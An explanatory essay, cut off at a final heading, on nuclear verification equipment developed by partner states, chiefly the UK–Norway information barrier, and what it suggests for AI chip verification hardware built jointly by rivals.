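# International partnerships that developed nuclear verification equipment, and what they imply for AI verification hardware built with rivals

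## The problem of an instrument that two distrustful parties must both accept

Nuclear verification equipment consists of the detectors, seals, cameras and software that one party uses to check what another declares about its nuclear weapons or material. Since the late 1990s, governments have developed some of this equipment together, usually with friendly states and occasionally with adversaries. Some researchers who study how states could check each other's compliance with agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) want rivals to build the checking devices together, and the nuclear partnerships are the obvious precedent.

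The inspector, which may be the other party or an international body acting for others, fears that a verification instrument will give false results. The host, whose facility, object or computers are being inspected, fears that it will reveal secrets. Each has good reason to suspect an instrument that the other built alone, because an inspector could hide a recorder in it and a host could rig it to show whatever the host wants.

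### A sealed container and a coloured light

Suppose a state declares that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead on its way to dismantlement. The inspectors may not open the container, so they would like to put a radiation detector next to it. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, which a good detector can identify through the container wall. The full reading can also reveal secret details of the weapon to a specialist. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), MacArthur, Hauck and Thron of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, identify this as the central problem of treaty monitoring. They point out that radiation instruments work well on waste and spent reactor fuel, where host and inspector can both look at all the data. But when the same detector measures a warhead, the host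 can no longer share the output.

The usual remedy is an information barrier, which is a set of equipment and procedures that takes the sensitive measurement and releases only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail. In the example, a small computer behind the detector compares the gamma-ray energies with criteria both parties set in advance, then turns on a green or red light. The criterion is often a threshold. The host and inspector might agree that it is safe to reveal that the plutonium exceeds a certain number of grams, even though the exact mass is secret.

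This protects the host very well but gives the inspectors almost no way to check whether the host's declaration is true. All they see is a light, which could be green because the container holds a warhead or because somebody wired it to turn green. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) calls such a covert feature a "hidden switch" and warns that ordinary testing may not find one, since a rigged device can work perfectly until someone triggers the switch.

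Each side must therefore check the instrument itself. The inspector's check, called authentication, makes sure that the equipment gives true readings and that nobody has altered it. The host's check, called certification, makes sure that the equipment is safe and cannot leak secrets. These terms come largely from the US weapons laboratories, which took them abroad. Tolk (2007), of Sandia National Laboratories, presented them to a Norwegian study group on disarmament in June 2007. Eight years later, his colleague Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, gave much the same definitions at a meeting in Beijing and added that they apply to the whole measuring system, not only the hardware.

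The word "authentication" causes confusion. According to Kouzes and Fuller, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has typically used it for checking that data are genuine. British documents also use it for confirming that a warhead is real. The American sense, checking the equipment, is the one that fits a shared instrument.

Managed access means the arrangements that let inspectors into a sensitive site while the host protects its secrets, for instance by escorting visitors and covering equipment. Chain of custody means the unbroken record and physical protection showing that nobody has swapped or altered an item or an instrument. Inspectors need it for the container, because a passing result is weak evidence about the contents the next day if somebody could have exchanged them overnight, and they need it just as much for the detector. MacArthur and colleagues call it extremely difficult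 for inspectors to maintain a chain of custody inside a building that the host controls, which is why inspectors care so much about seals and casings that show tampering.

### Three ways to build it

Most IAEA inspections follow the first arrangement that MacArthur and colleagues describe, in which the inspector designs, builds and authenticates the instrument, and the host then gets an opportunity to certify it. When the inspected objects are secret, the host tends to design, build and certify the instrument instead, and the inspector then gets a chance to authenticate it, though often a very constrained one. Kouzes and Fuller thought the host would most likely supply the instrument wherever inspectors have to deal with sensitive items.

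Under both arrangements, each party wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private before it is used, but only one can be.

The third arrangement is joint development. The parties design the instrument together, collaborate as far as they can on building and testing it, and each keep an identical copy. Neither may include a "black box", meaning any part or procedure that the other does not fully understand. The hope is that each side will raise its doubts during design, when the instrument is still easy to change. Joint development does not by itself determine who gets to examine the instrument in private last, so MacArthur and colleagues add further steps, chiefly letting the inspector pick at random from several identical machines that the host has already certified.

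The paper concedes that the host demands total confidence that nothing leaks, while the inspector has to accept "appropriate" confidence in the result. It offers two counterweights to this imbalance: today's host will be tomorrow's inspector, and either party can veto the design. The first disappears if the inspector has no warheads to show in return. More seriously, the paper assumes that both parties are committed to the agreement and leaves out the case where one is not. In AI, people worry about exactly that case, in which a state signs up while looking for a way to cheat.

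### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids

States keep information about their warheads secret partly for national security and partly because of treaty law. The legal side comes from the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which its parties extended indefinitely in 1995. The treaty's text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state ("weapon state") as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-weapon state.

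Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, weapon states promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them. They also may not "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, non-weapon states promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons, and not to seek or receive help in making them.

Neither article mentions inspections, but detailed knowledge of how a warhead is put together would help someone build one. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a working paper the two countries submitted to that year's treaty review conference, therefore treats unrestricted access to warheads as a breach of both states' obligations. Even if Britain trusted Norway completely, it would not be free to show Norway everything, and Norwegian inspectors have their own legal duty not to learn too much. To comply with Articles I and II,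 the two countries held a practice inspection in Norway, with Norway playing the weapon state and Britain the non-weapon state, and used a harmless surrogate containing radioactive cobalt-60 in place of a warhead.

The ban on assistance in Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers only help to non-weapon states. Washington therefore keeps Moscow from seeing the inside of a warhead mainly because of its own secrecy rules and because Moscow could use the knowledge. The AI case is closer to this one, since the host worries about a competitor who would profit from what it sees.

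### Four programmes

The UK–Norway Initiative grew out of a British offer at the 2005 NPT review conference to explore verification work with other governments. From early 2007, the British Ministry of Defence and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which looks after Britain's warheads, worked with four Norwegian laboratories, with the non-governmental organisation VERTIC as an independent observer. The partners set out to build an information barrier together and to practise managed access. They described this as the first attempt by a weapon state and a non-weapon state to collaborate in the field.

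The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) is much larger, with 30 member countries plus the European Union by 2024, according to Switzerland and the United States' *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). It aims to find practical ways for many countries to take part in verifying disarmament. The US State Department launched it in December 2014 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, according to the European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024). The list of members includes the United States, Britain and France but not China or Russia, though Hiroshima for Peace's *(10) Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions* records that both attended the first phase, from 2015 to 2017, as observers.

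The IAEA carries out routine nuclear verification. Article III of the NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept its safeguards, which check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency uses material accounts, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The European Union has its own nuclear inspectors, and its Joint Research Centre develops and tests instruments for both inspectorates. Some of these are joint-use equipment, meaning that two authorities use data from the same instrument but draw their own conclusions.

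Britain's verification programme, centred on AWE, supports the government's commitment to disarmament under Article VI of the NPT. An early AWE study linked the work to the 1998 Strategic Defence Review and listed what a warhead reduction regime would have to ensure, including that nobody adds warheads beyond an agreed level and that the warheads presented for dismantlement are real. Under the standard in the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, a note of March 2010, both parties must approve equipment as conforming to an agreed specification, unable to acquire sensitive information, and limited to agreed tasks. Britain has also worked closely with the United States. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) lists their managed access exercises, joint measurements and expert workshops.

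### The same problem with AI chips

AI verification hardware means devices in or beside AI chips that let an outside party check claims about what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes security features built into the chip, network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.

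A host might claim, for example, that its chips are only running a finished AI model for users, not training a new one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest one way to support such a claim. Training across many chips requires them to exchange a lot of data, while chips generating text need to exchange little with the outside. An inspector could therefore have the host divide its chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict the connections between groups so that text passes easily but training updates do not. The host might also claim that it is running the agreed model, which the other side tested for dangerous abilities. The device would then have to confirm that the code and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) match those of the tested model, without showing either to the inspector.

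The same two fears arise in AI verification, where the secrets are the model's weights, code and data instead of a warhead design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) states them as requirements for a device that would monitor a data centre's traffic. The operator must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in that traffic, and the verifier must not be able to use the device to extract the operator's secrets.

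Scher and Thiergart consider a bilateral agreement under which the United States and China check each other. Some of the checks they describe require computers that all parties trust, which they call "a tall order", and they say development of such computers must start early. Baker and colleagues likewise assume that both sides have vetted the network taps, and they warned in July 2025 that many of the technologies they survey did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested. This makes a fairly direct case for developing the devices jointly, because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept a sealed device from the other, and examining a finished chip for sabotage is far harder than agreeing on its design from the start.

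There are also reasons for doubt. Cankaya and colleagues consider trust in a single shared component so hard to establish that they designed their device not to need it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey that seeks lessons from existing inspection regimes, finds significant limitations in each analogy and notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build. Recent work also leaves open how two rivals would check each other. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement for AI agreements, expressly leaves out how the United States and China would each confirm that the other enforces the rules at home.

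Norway and the United Kingdom wrote that joint design was "essential" if both parties were to have confidence in the result, because the instrument showed them only a coloured light. The argument is sensible, but it comes from two allies who had just built the instrument. Better evidence that joint development adds something one side's own equipment would not give would be a party that had refused or doubted the other side's instrument and then accepted one it had helped to design. Joint projects also train people and help laboratories get to know each other, which is worth having, but a series of workshops might do that for less money.

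The evidence is of several kinds, each with its own weak spot:

- A built prototype proves that two states can agree on one design and make it work, but the builders were allies with no motive to cheat each other.
- Engineering analysis can work out what each side is able to check, though only against the tricks that the engineers thought of.
- Role-play exercises bring out practical trouble between hosts and inspectors, who know all along that no real secret is at risk.
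- Measurements on real warheads test the physics on the true object, with only people cleared to see the data in the room.
- Working groups produce shared concepts and lists of options, and agreement on paper costs a government little.
- Equipment in daily use shows what lasts for years in working plants, mostly on material whose measurements are not weapon secrets.
- Projects between adversaries come closest to the AI case, but there are few of them, and they depended heavily on the politics of their time.

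## A built prototype: the UK–Norway information barrier

In 2007 Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together, which they wanted to be simple, robust and fairly cheap. According to Reistad in *Disarmament Verification*, they also wanted to understand how two governments can build equipment that both will continue to trust. The machine works in the laboratory, but it is harder to judge how much the two countries learned about trust.

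### From cobalt to plutonium

The partners agreed on one design and built two prototypes. AWE made one in Britain, and the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment made the other in Norway. Both countries therefore had engineers who had assembled the instrument themselves and knew what should be inside it.

The first software could recognise only cobalt-60, which stood in for plutonium in the mock bomb that the partners used for their inspection exercises. Cobalt-60 gives off two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies, so it is far easier to identify than the make-up of a piece of plutonium. Using it let the engineers work on the design without discussing what real warheads contain. They ran both prototypes through an agreed test programme and then took them to a mock dismantlement in Norway in June 2009. According to *Research into Nuclear Disarmament*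 (2012), by NORSAR, one of the Norwegian laboratories involved, the inspectors used the system four times, and each time it confirmed that the cobalt-60 was present.

The version for real plutonium took longer to build. In May 2011, Høibråten reported in *NWS and NNWS* that it was nearly complete and that outside experts should review the system. In autumn 2012, the partners took the instrument to Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and measured plutonium samples of differing composition, each weighing hundreds of grams. Inspectors from Euratom, the EU body that safeguards nuclear material, were present. The partners then changed the instrument to make its results more accurate, according to the working paper they submitted to the 2015 NPT review conference. In 2014, they tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised reference samples. They promised detailed technical reports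 for later in 2015, and the design files came out in 2016.

The partners took about five years to get from their first meetings to a plutonium measurement, and about seven to reach the reference samples. That is slow for a device that performs a single check, especially between allies. The delay was presumably due in part to the same small group also running inspection exercises.

### From gamma rays to one light

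The system has two parts, a germanium detector and an electronic unit. The detector sits next to the container and registers the gamma rays that come through the wall. Germanium costs more than other detector materials but separates gamma-ray energies much more finely, which matters because several of plutonium's energies lie close together. The electronic unit sorts the detector's pulses by energy and counts them to produce a spectrum, a chart of counts against energy. Every radioactive isotope produces peaks in the spectrum at its own characteristic energies.

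The software looks for the peaks of two isotopes, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. Plutonium made for weapons contains little plutonium-240, while plutonium from power-reactor fuel contains much more. A high ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 therefore suggests weapons-grade material. The instrument tests only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold, because the host may consider the exact figure secret.

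To get from peaks to a ratio, the software has to correct for the fact that the two isotopes do not produce gamma rays equally readily. The number of counts in a peak, $C$, depends on the number of atoms $N$, the rate $\lambda$ at which they decay, the fraction $b$ of decays that give off that particular gamma ray, and the fraction $\varepsilon$ of those gamma rays that escape the container and register in the detector. Dividing one isotope's counts by the other's and rearranging gives

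$$\frac{N_{239}}{N_{240}} = \frac{C_{239}}{C_{240}} \times \frac{\lambda_{240}\, b_{240}\, \varepsilon_{240}}{\lambda_{239}\, b_{239}\, \varepsilon_{239}}$$

Standard tables list the measured values of $\lambda$ and $b$. The values of $\varepsilon$ depend on the container, but if the two peaks lie close together in energy, the container wall weakens both by nearly the same amount and the effect almost cancels in the ratio. So the inspectors do not need to know how thick the container is or how much plutonium it holds, both of which the host might want to keep secret.

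The drawback is that a ratio does not measure quantity, so a lump of weapons-grade plutonium much too small for a bomb could in principle pass. The UK government's *Presentation on the UK Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* lists mass among the properties that inspectors might check, and in 2012 NORSAR still listed a mass test among the proposed additions. The instrument that the partners described in 2015 tested only for the presence of plutonium and its isotopic ratio. A mass test also requires the host to declare a minimum mass for inspectors to check.

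Once the software has produced a result, the unit turns on the green or red light and immediately deletes everything it has recorded. Inspectors who see a red light cannot find out whether the plutonium was of the wrong grade, the container was empty or the detector was faulty.

The partners made the electronic unit easy to take apart and inspect. It runs on batteries and consists of standard commercial components in separate modules. *Design Guidelines for Authentication* (Geelhood, 2001) had recommended something close to this: simple hardware without spare functions, a layout that people can examine by eye, identical modules, and as little operating system as possible. Before a measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to swap out any module so that they can take it away and check it thoroughly. After a measurement, they can check every module except the one that processed the data,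 presumably because it has held the secret spectrum. A cheating host would most want to alter that module, so the inspectors cannot examine the most important part once they know it was the one used.

*Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a later information barrier built on the Red Pitaya, a single-board computer that anyone can buy, rather than on a custom design like the UK–Norway unit. The hope is that laboratories will settle on one common, heavily tested platform. A popular board can be easier to trust because many more people have looked for faults in it. However, it also comes with functions the measurement does not need, which a custom unit could leave out, and somebody has to make sure that they stay off.

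### Why the partners wrote the software twice

The processor runs binary code, which people can hardly read. To learn what the instrument does, an inspector has to read the program in a more legible form and then check that the binary code in the machine matches it. The partners tried two ways of making this easier.

They wrote one version in Ada, a high-level programming language in which a competent reader can follow the calculation fairly directly. A program called a compiler then translates the Ada text into binary code. Compilers are large and complicated, and somebody who tampered with one could make it insert a hidden switch into the binary code that appears nowhere in the Ada text. An inspector who has read every line of Ada still has to check the compiler or trust it.

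They wrote the other version in assembly code, a low-level language in which each line corresponds closely to one processor instruction. An assembler, which converts this code to binary, does a much simpler job than a compiler, so an inspector can compare the text with the binary almost line by line. However, the program is longer and its purpose is harder to see, so a reader could confirm that a line adds two numbers without noticing that they are the wrong numbers.

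The choice is therefore between a program that is easy to understand and one whose translation is easy to check. Norway and the United Kingdom wrote both versions to find out which would be easier to authenticate, but their 2015 working paper describes the experiment without giving a result. A practical answer would help anyone designing a device for two parties that distrust each other.

Engineers can also check the two versions against each other by feeding both the same recorded spectrum. If the answers differ, at least one program contains an error or an alteration. However, both versions use the same mathematical analysis, so a mistake in the mathematics would give the same wrong answer in both.

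### Agreeing on a threshold and on error rates

By 2015 the partners had used their plutonium tests to estimate how often the instrument would wrongly pass or fail an item in a laboratory. Their working paper gives neither those error rates nor the threshold. Readers need both, because the rates depend on where the threshold is set.

The ratio is easier to use inverted, as plutonium-240 divided by plutonium-239, so that a low number means weapons-grade. A Russian-built device from the same family used this ratio and passed plutonium below 0.1, meaning it required more than ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. Suppose, for illustration, that two parties also choose 0.10, and that the instrument's readings are normally distributed around the true value with a standard error of 0.01. An item with a true ratio of 0.08 is two standard errors below the threshold and passes 97.7% of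 the time. An item at 0.095 also meets the criterion but is only half a standard error below the threshold, so it passes 69% of the time. An item at 0.12 does not meet the criterion but still passes 2.3% of the time.

The parties could move the pass mark, meaning the reading at which the light changes colour, while leaving the agreed criterion at 0.10. This is what would happen:

| True ratio of the item | Passes with pass mark 0.09 | Passes with pass mark 0.10 | Passes with pass mark 0.11 |
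|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.095 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| 0.12 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

An honest host would prefer the right-hand column, because a red light on a genuine warhead looks like cheating, while the inspector would prefer the left-hand column. Two governments could sign a treaty that specified 0.10, each believing it had secured what it wanted, and discover the disagreement only when the first borderline item turned the light red.

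The chance of at least one wrong result grows with the number of measurements. If a host presents ten genuine warheads at 0.08, the chance that at least one fails is about 21%. The parties will want a rule for handling failures, but the obvious one, measuring again, would also help a cheating host, who would have the same 21% chance of getting an item at 0.12 to pass within ten attempts.

Repeated measurements can also reveal the host's secret. An inspector who knows the standard error and sees the light turn green in 69 out of 100 measurements of one item can work out that its ratio is close to 0.095, which the information barrier was supposed to hide. So the host has a reason to limit repeats even when it has nothing to gain by cheating.

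Measuring for longer helps somewhat. If the scatter comes only from the random arrival of gamma rays, quadrupling the counting time halves the standard error to 0.005. The item at 0.095 then passes 84% of the time, and the one at 0.12 almost never passes. But the host has to allow the detector next to its warhead for four times as long, and the extra time doesn't reduce an error that shifts every reading in the same direction.

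All this assumes that the item's true ratio is known, but in an inspection nobody on the inspector's side knows it. Norway and the United Kingdom name interpreting results from unknown items as the next challenge. With the pass mark at 0.10, a green light is about 43 times as likely from an item at 0.08 as from one at 0.12, so it is good evidence that the ratio is not 0.12. It is only about three times as likely from an item at 0.08 as from one at 0.105. If the host has put weapons-grade plutonium from a storage vault into the container, a green light is exactly as likely as it would be for a warhead.

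That last case is the "initialisation problem", the difficulty of showing that the first item presented is the declared weapon. Better detectors and longer measurements cannot solve it for this device, because the plutonium does have the right ratio. NORSAR likewise concludes from the 2009 exercise that a barrier of this kind can show that an object is consistent with a nuclear weapon but can never definitively identify one. The inspectors therefore asked for documents on the mock bomb's history, but documents supplied by the host are weak evidence unless measurements support them.

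More detailed measurements may not settle the matter either. *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures* (2024) treats the uniqueness of a warhead's gamma-ray signature as an open research question. It also simulates testing hoax objects on three other confirmation systems, two from Princeton University and one from Sandia.

### What reviewers made of it

Eight years after Høibråten asked for a review of the system, some of the Norwegians involved re-examined its algorithm. In *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) reanalysed gamma-ray data that the project had collected from plutonium samples during development. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how the software fits peaks, which means separating the counts in a peak from the other counts beneath it. They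 also concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and they examined how other radioactive sources could spoil the result.

Longer counting times do not correct these errors. In the example above, a background problem that lowered every reading by 0.01 would let the item at 0.12 pass 16% of the time instead of 2%, the same effect as moving the pass mark to 0.11. A host that understood the flaw could trigger it by hiding a suitable source near the plutonium. Comparing the Ada and assembly versions would not have exposed the flaw, because they share the same mathematics.

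Two years later Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, tried the algorithm on measurements of used reactor fuel, a messy test because the fuel contains many radioactive substances besides plutonium. The results agreed well overall with those of PC-FRAM, an established program for working out the isotopic composition of nuclear material. They attributed the remaining discrepancies to the other radioactive substances and to the two methods' use of different parts of the spectrum. The agreement is encouraging about the basic calculation but less informative about deliberate deception, because nobody had arranged the spent fuel to fool the algorithm.

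Both teams include people from laboratories that took part in the initiative. If anything, this makes their criticisms more believable, since they were finding fault with their own project. But the review shows that the partners could catch honest mistakes when they had full access to the data and no deadline, whereas an inspector facing a hostile host would have a deadline and lack full access.

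The best-known outside survey, Yan and Glaser's *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015), covers the device much more briefly, as one of seven systems, most of them American, that check declared properties of warheads. Yan came from the Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry, part of the Chinese academy that works on nuclear weapons, and was also working at Princeton. In 2011 his institute had completed its own information barrier for plutonium components, which could check six properties, compared with two for the UK–Norway device. According to a table note in the survey, the British and Norwegian researchers had so far used only substitute gamma-ray sources, cobalt-60 and sodium-22. This was out of date, because the partners had already reported their plutonium measurements of 2012 and 2014.

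Yan and Glaser regard the two sides' fears of a hidden switch and of a leak as serious obstacles to adopting any information barrier. A project summary by Sandia National Laboratories likewise describes a barrier that inspectors can authenticate as the crux of warhead verification.

The partners call the finished instrument a "research tool" for studying joint confidence and warn that several factors would make it challenging to use in a real inspection. They also doubt that equipment designed without a particular treaty in mind can simply go into service, because a sensitive building may restrict what people can bring in and how long they can spend setting it up. At a workshop the two countries held in London in December 2011, delegates from 12 non-weapon states and the United States broadly accepted that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development.

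### What two allies could not test

The device shows that a weapon state and a non-weapon state can write a common specification, build working instruments from it in separate countries and move from a surrogate to real plutonium without discussing anything that would help someone make a bomb. The British also found the Norwegians useful as colleagues. NORSAR reports that the Norwegians' fresh perspective challenged long-standing British opinions, a benefit that a government designing its instrument alone does not get.

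Evidence that joint design made either party trust the result more is much harder to find. In the 2009 exercise, the host supplied all the equipment used in the secure area and its staff took the measurements, which is realistic. But the players only pretended to authenticate and certify the instruments. The inspectors assumed from the start that the information barrier was trustworthy, and it then worked. A more demanding test would have one country hide a switch in one of the prototypes and the other country try to find it.

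A follow-up exercise at an AWE site in 2010 hints at what happens when the host is less helpful. The British hosts, told to put security first, would not discuss how the container was built and said little about the room where the detector was to go. The Norwegian inspectors began to wonder whether the host could spoof the measurement, and they could not work out a suitable inspection strategy. Norway had helped design the information barrier, but that did not remove the inspectors' doubt, which concerned the container and the room.

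Other governments would also have to agree on what to measure. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, a conference version of their survey, Yan and Glaser point out that several weapon states have built information barriers but have no common design standards and do not agree on threshold values even for basic properties such as plutonium mass. They propose that laboratories from weapon and non-weapon states jointly develop a barrier that is easier to authenticate, a minimum list of properties to check, and a shared test object for comparing their instruments.

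A joint project between rivals would probably run into trouble first over a pass/fail threshold. Britain and Norway were not inspecting real warheads, so when the instrument wrongly failed a sample at Dounreay, the engineers were able to open it up, look at the whole spectrum together and adjust the software. With a real warhead in the container, the host could not let the inspectors see that spectrum, and any adjustment it proposed would make the inspectors suspicious.

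## Engineering studies of how each side can check shared equipment

In the 2009 exercise, the players pretended to authenticate and certify their instruments. Engineers at the American and British weapons laboratories have been working out how to do both for real since about 1999. Most of this work is analysis on paper, which works well for finding weaknesses but cannot show whether a suspicious government would accept the result.

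### A specification that rules out everything else

A joint project would start by listing what the instrument is supposed to do. Brotz argues in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that this list should be complete and that the agreement should forbid any function not on it. Each side then has to confirm that the instrument does everything on the list and nothing else. The second part is much harder, because an engineer can show that a detector recognises plutonium by giving it some, but no such test can show that it has no other functions.

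Brotz therefore breaks the job into small steps. Engineers turn the specification into a circuit diagram, the diagram into a list of connections, and the list into a board layout. At each step, the parties compare the new document with the last one they accepted. Sometimes they can compare the two exactly, and a single differing bit counts as a failure. More often, somebody has to judge whether two different documents describe the same behavior. That leaves room for doubt, and in many cases the tools for judging this do not exist yet. Brotz proposes measuring such tools' error rates by deliberately altering designs and counting how many alterations the tools catch.

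A joint specification protects both sides against later additions, but not against mistakes in the specification itself. If the agreed method is wrong, as it was in the UK–Norway instrument's treatment of background radiation, checking equipment against the specification will not reveal the mistake. MacArthur and colleagues point out that secrecy rules and building requirements can differ between countries, so each design is specific to a particular host. Two rivals who inspect each other might therefore have to negotiate two instruments.

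### Simple parts and readable code

Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001), in *Authentication Procedures*, report the advice of a US government task force on checking monitoring equipment. They call unnecessary functions "extremely expensive" because somebody has to examine each one and how it interacts with the rest, and they would accept an older, slower processor to avoid them. A simpler machine helps both sides because it has fewer places to hide a switch or a recorder. They also want the instrument to have no way of detecting whether it is in open mode, with the data on view, or closed mode, with a secret object in front of it. Otherwise, a rigged program could give correct readings in every test and false ones on warheads.

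Equipment built from modules is easier still to check. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, describe a neutron detector that comes apart into six plastic slabs. They consider a module's size more important than its complexity, because inspectors can take a small part back to their own laboratory and examine it for as long as they like. If the parts are too small, though, people lose track of which is which. Modules that work on their own may also fail when connected, and Kouzes and colleagues warn that an information barrier makes such faults harder to trace.

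Both parties also need the drawings and source code, so that the inspector can look for a hidden switch and the host for an information leak. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (2012), a British Pugwash Group review by Anderson, Beach and colleagues, reports that AWE favours software that the two sides write together and that is simple enough for mathematical proof. Someone must still show that the actual instrument matches the drawings and code, which is why Britain and Norway tried both Ada and assembly code.

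### Buying parts anonymously

A "blind buy" is an anonymous purchase, so that an adversary does not know which parts to tamper with. In a talk in Norway, *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, Tolk (2007) recommends blind buys for all hardware and software where possible, including compilers. He also suggests buying enough processors at the outset for the entire inspection regime, preferably from one production lot so that they are easier to compare.

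An anonymous purchase reassures mainly the buyer. If the host buys the processors, the inspector has only the host's word that the purchase was anonymous and that nobody has touched them since. Brotz therefore treats shop-bought equipment as supplied by whichever party last had it alone. The parties could buy the equipment together, but this would make them somewhat less anonymous.

Anonymity also does not help if the manufacturer has altered every chip it sells. Buying from a single lot increases this risk, because one bad lot would supply every instrument for the life of the treaty.

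### Twenty copies, ten of them for the workbench

Both parties want to be the last to examine the instrument, and the laboratories' main solution is random selection. The inspector picks one of the copies certified by the host for use and at least one to take home, and the parties store the rest under joint seal as spares. The host can release the take-home copies because they have never been near a warhead. The inspector can take them apart, knowing that they were as likely to be chosen for the inspection as the copy that was used.

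The inspector can also keep its methods private. MacArthur and colleagues want the parties to share points of access to the equipment but not their checking procedures, so each side would do some of its most important work alone even in a joint project. Kouzes and colleagues regard the host's ignorance of the inspector's procedures as a deterrent.

Suppose there are 20 copies, the inspectors take 10 apart, and they use one of the remaining 10. If $k$ copies are altered and a teardown always reveals an alteration, the chance that the inspectors miss all of them is

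$$P(\text{miss}) = \binom{20-k}{10} \Big/ \binom{20}{10}$$

The chance that an altered copy then goes into use is $P(\text{miss}) \times k/10$, because $k$ of the 10 remaining copies are altered.

| Altered copies out of 20 | Inspectors find at least one | An altered copy enters use undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | under 0.001% |

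A cheating host does best by altering a single copy, which gives it a 5% chance of success, a 50% chance of getting caught, and a 45% chance that the altered copy stays in storage. Those are poor odds for a government that would face serious consequences if caught.

With 20 copies, the altered one has a 5% chance of being the one the inspectors use, whether they take apart one copy or 19. Taking more apart makes the host more likely to be caught, so an inspector who mainly wants to deter cheating should pay for teardowns. An inspector who mainly fears a single false result should pay for more copies, because they make the altered one less likely to be used.

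The 5% figure also applies only to one use of one copy. If all 10 remaining copies go into service over the years, there is a 50% chance that the altered one is among them.

The calculation assumes that the copies don't change after the inspectors choose them, which depends on the chain of custody in the host's building. *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* says that the method, though often seen as a panacea, only changes the problem, making time and access easier to manage and custody harder. Two years later, MacArthur and colleagues added that random selection can be "cumbersome and expensive".

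The calculation also assumes that tearing down an altered copy always reveals the alteration. If it does so only one time in five, independently each time, the chance of finding at least one of five altered copies falls from 98.4% to about 41%.

### When every copy has the same flaw

Treating the inspections of different copies as independent is optimistic, because inspectors will miss an alteration in every copy if it is too small for their microscope to detect.

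This matters most when all 20 copies have the same flaw, either because the parties agreed on a bad design or because every copy contains the same compromised chip. The inspectors will then use a flawed copy whichever one they choose. Taking apart one copy is enough to find the flaw if a teardown can reveal it, and otherwise taking apart all 20 won't help. Tolk recommends comparing parts with a "golden copy", a reference sample bought through a trusted channel. But if the golden copy came from the same factory, it has the same flaw, so the comparison won't reveal it.

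The problem is especially clear with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that leaves the factory with its logic unconnected and becomes a particular circuit when the user loads a configuration. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* separates the user's configuration from the manufacturer's silicon and covers only the configuration. Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn (2025), in *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?*, still treat checking the silicon as a challenge for chip buyers.

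An FPGA does have an advantage here because its manufacturer does not know what circuit the chip will become, and so has trouble planting a switch that affects it usefully. The parties could also build two versions of the instrument with chips from different makers and measure each container with both. If somebody triggered a switch in one version, the two instruments would show different lights. This comparison would not reveal a design flaw that both versions share.

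### Checking the software on an untrusted computer

Before a measurement, the inspector wants to know that the instrument contains the agreed program. The inspector cannot confirm this by having the instrument compute the program's hash, a short number commonly used to check files because it changes if anything in the file changes. A rigged computer can skip the calculation and display the number the inspector expects, as Tolk (2007) explains in *Cryptography for Information Barriers*.

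His solution is a keyed hash, whose result depends on both the program and a number called the key. The inspector can choose a new key on the spot, give it to the instrument and to a trusted machine holding the agreed program, and compare the results. The host cannot prepare the result in advance because it does not know the key.

A rigged instrument with enough spare memory could defeat this check by storing the agreed program next to the altered one and computing the hash from the untouched copy. This is another reason to leave out spare parts. The method also requires a machine the inspector already trusts. It creates a new worry for the host because the inspector puts numbers into the instrument and takes numbers out, so the host will want the check done while the memory holds nothing secret.

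A Sandia patent, *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification*, describes a similar check for an FPGA while it is running. A small circuit inside the chip and a device outside it start from a shared key and produce sequences of numbers, which match as long as the chip has its approved configuration. The check works without anyone reading out the configuration, but it does not cover the underlying silicon.

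### Seals and joint storage

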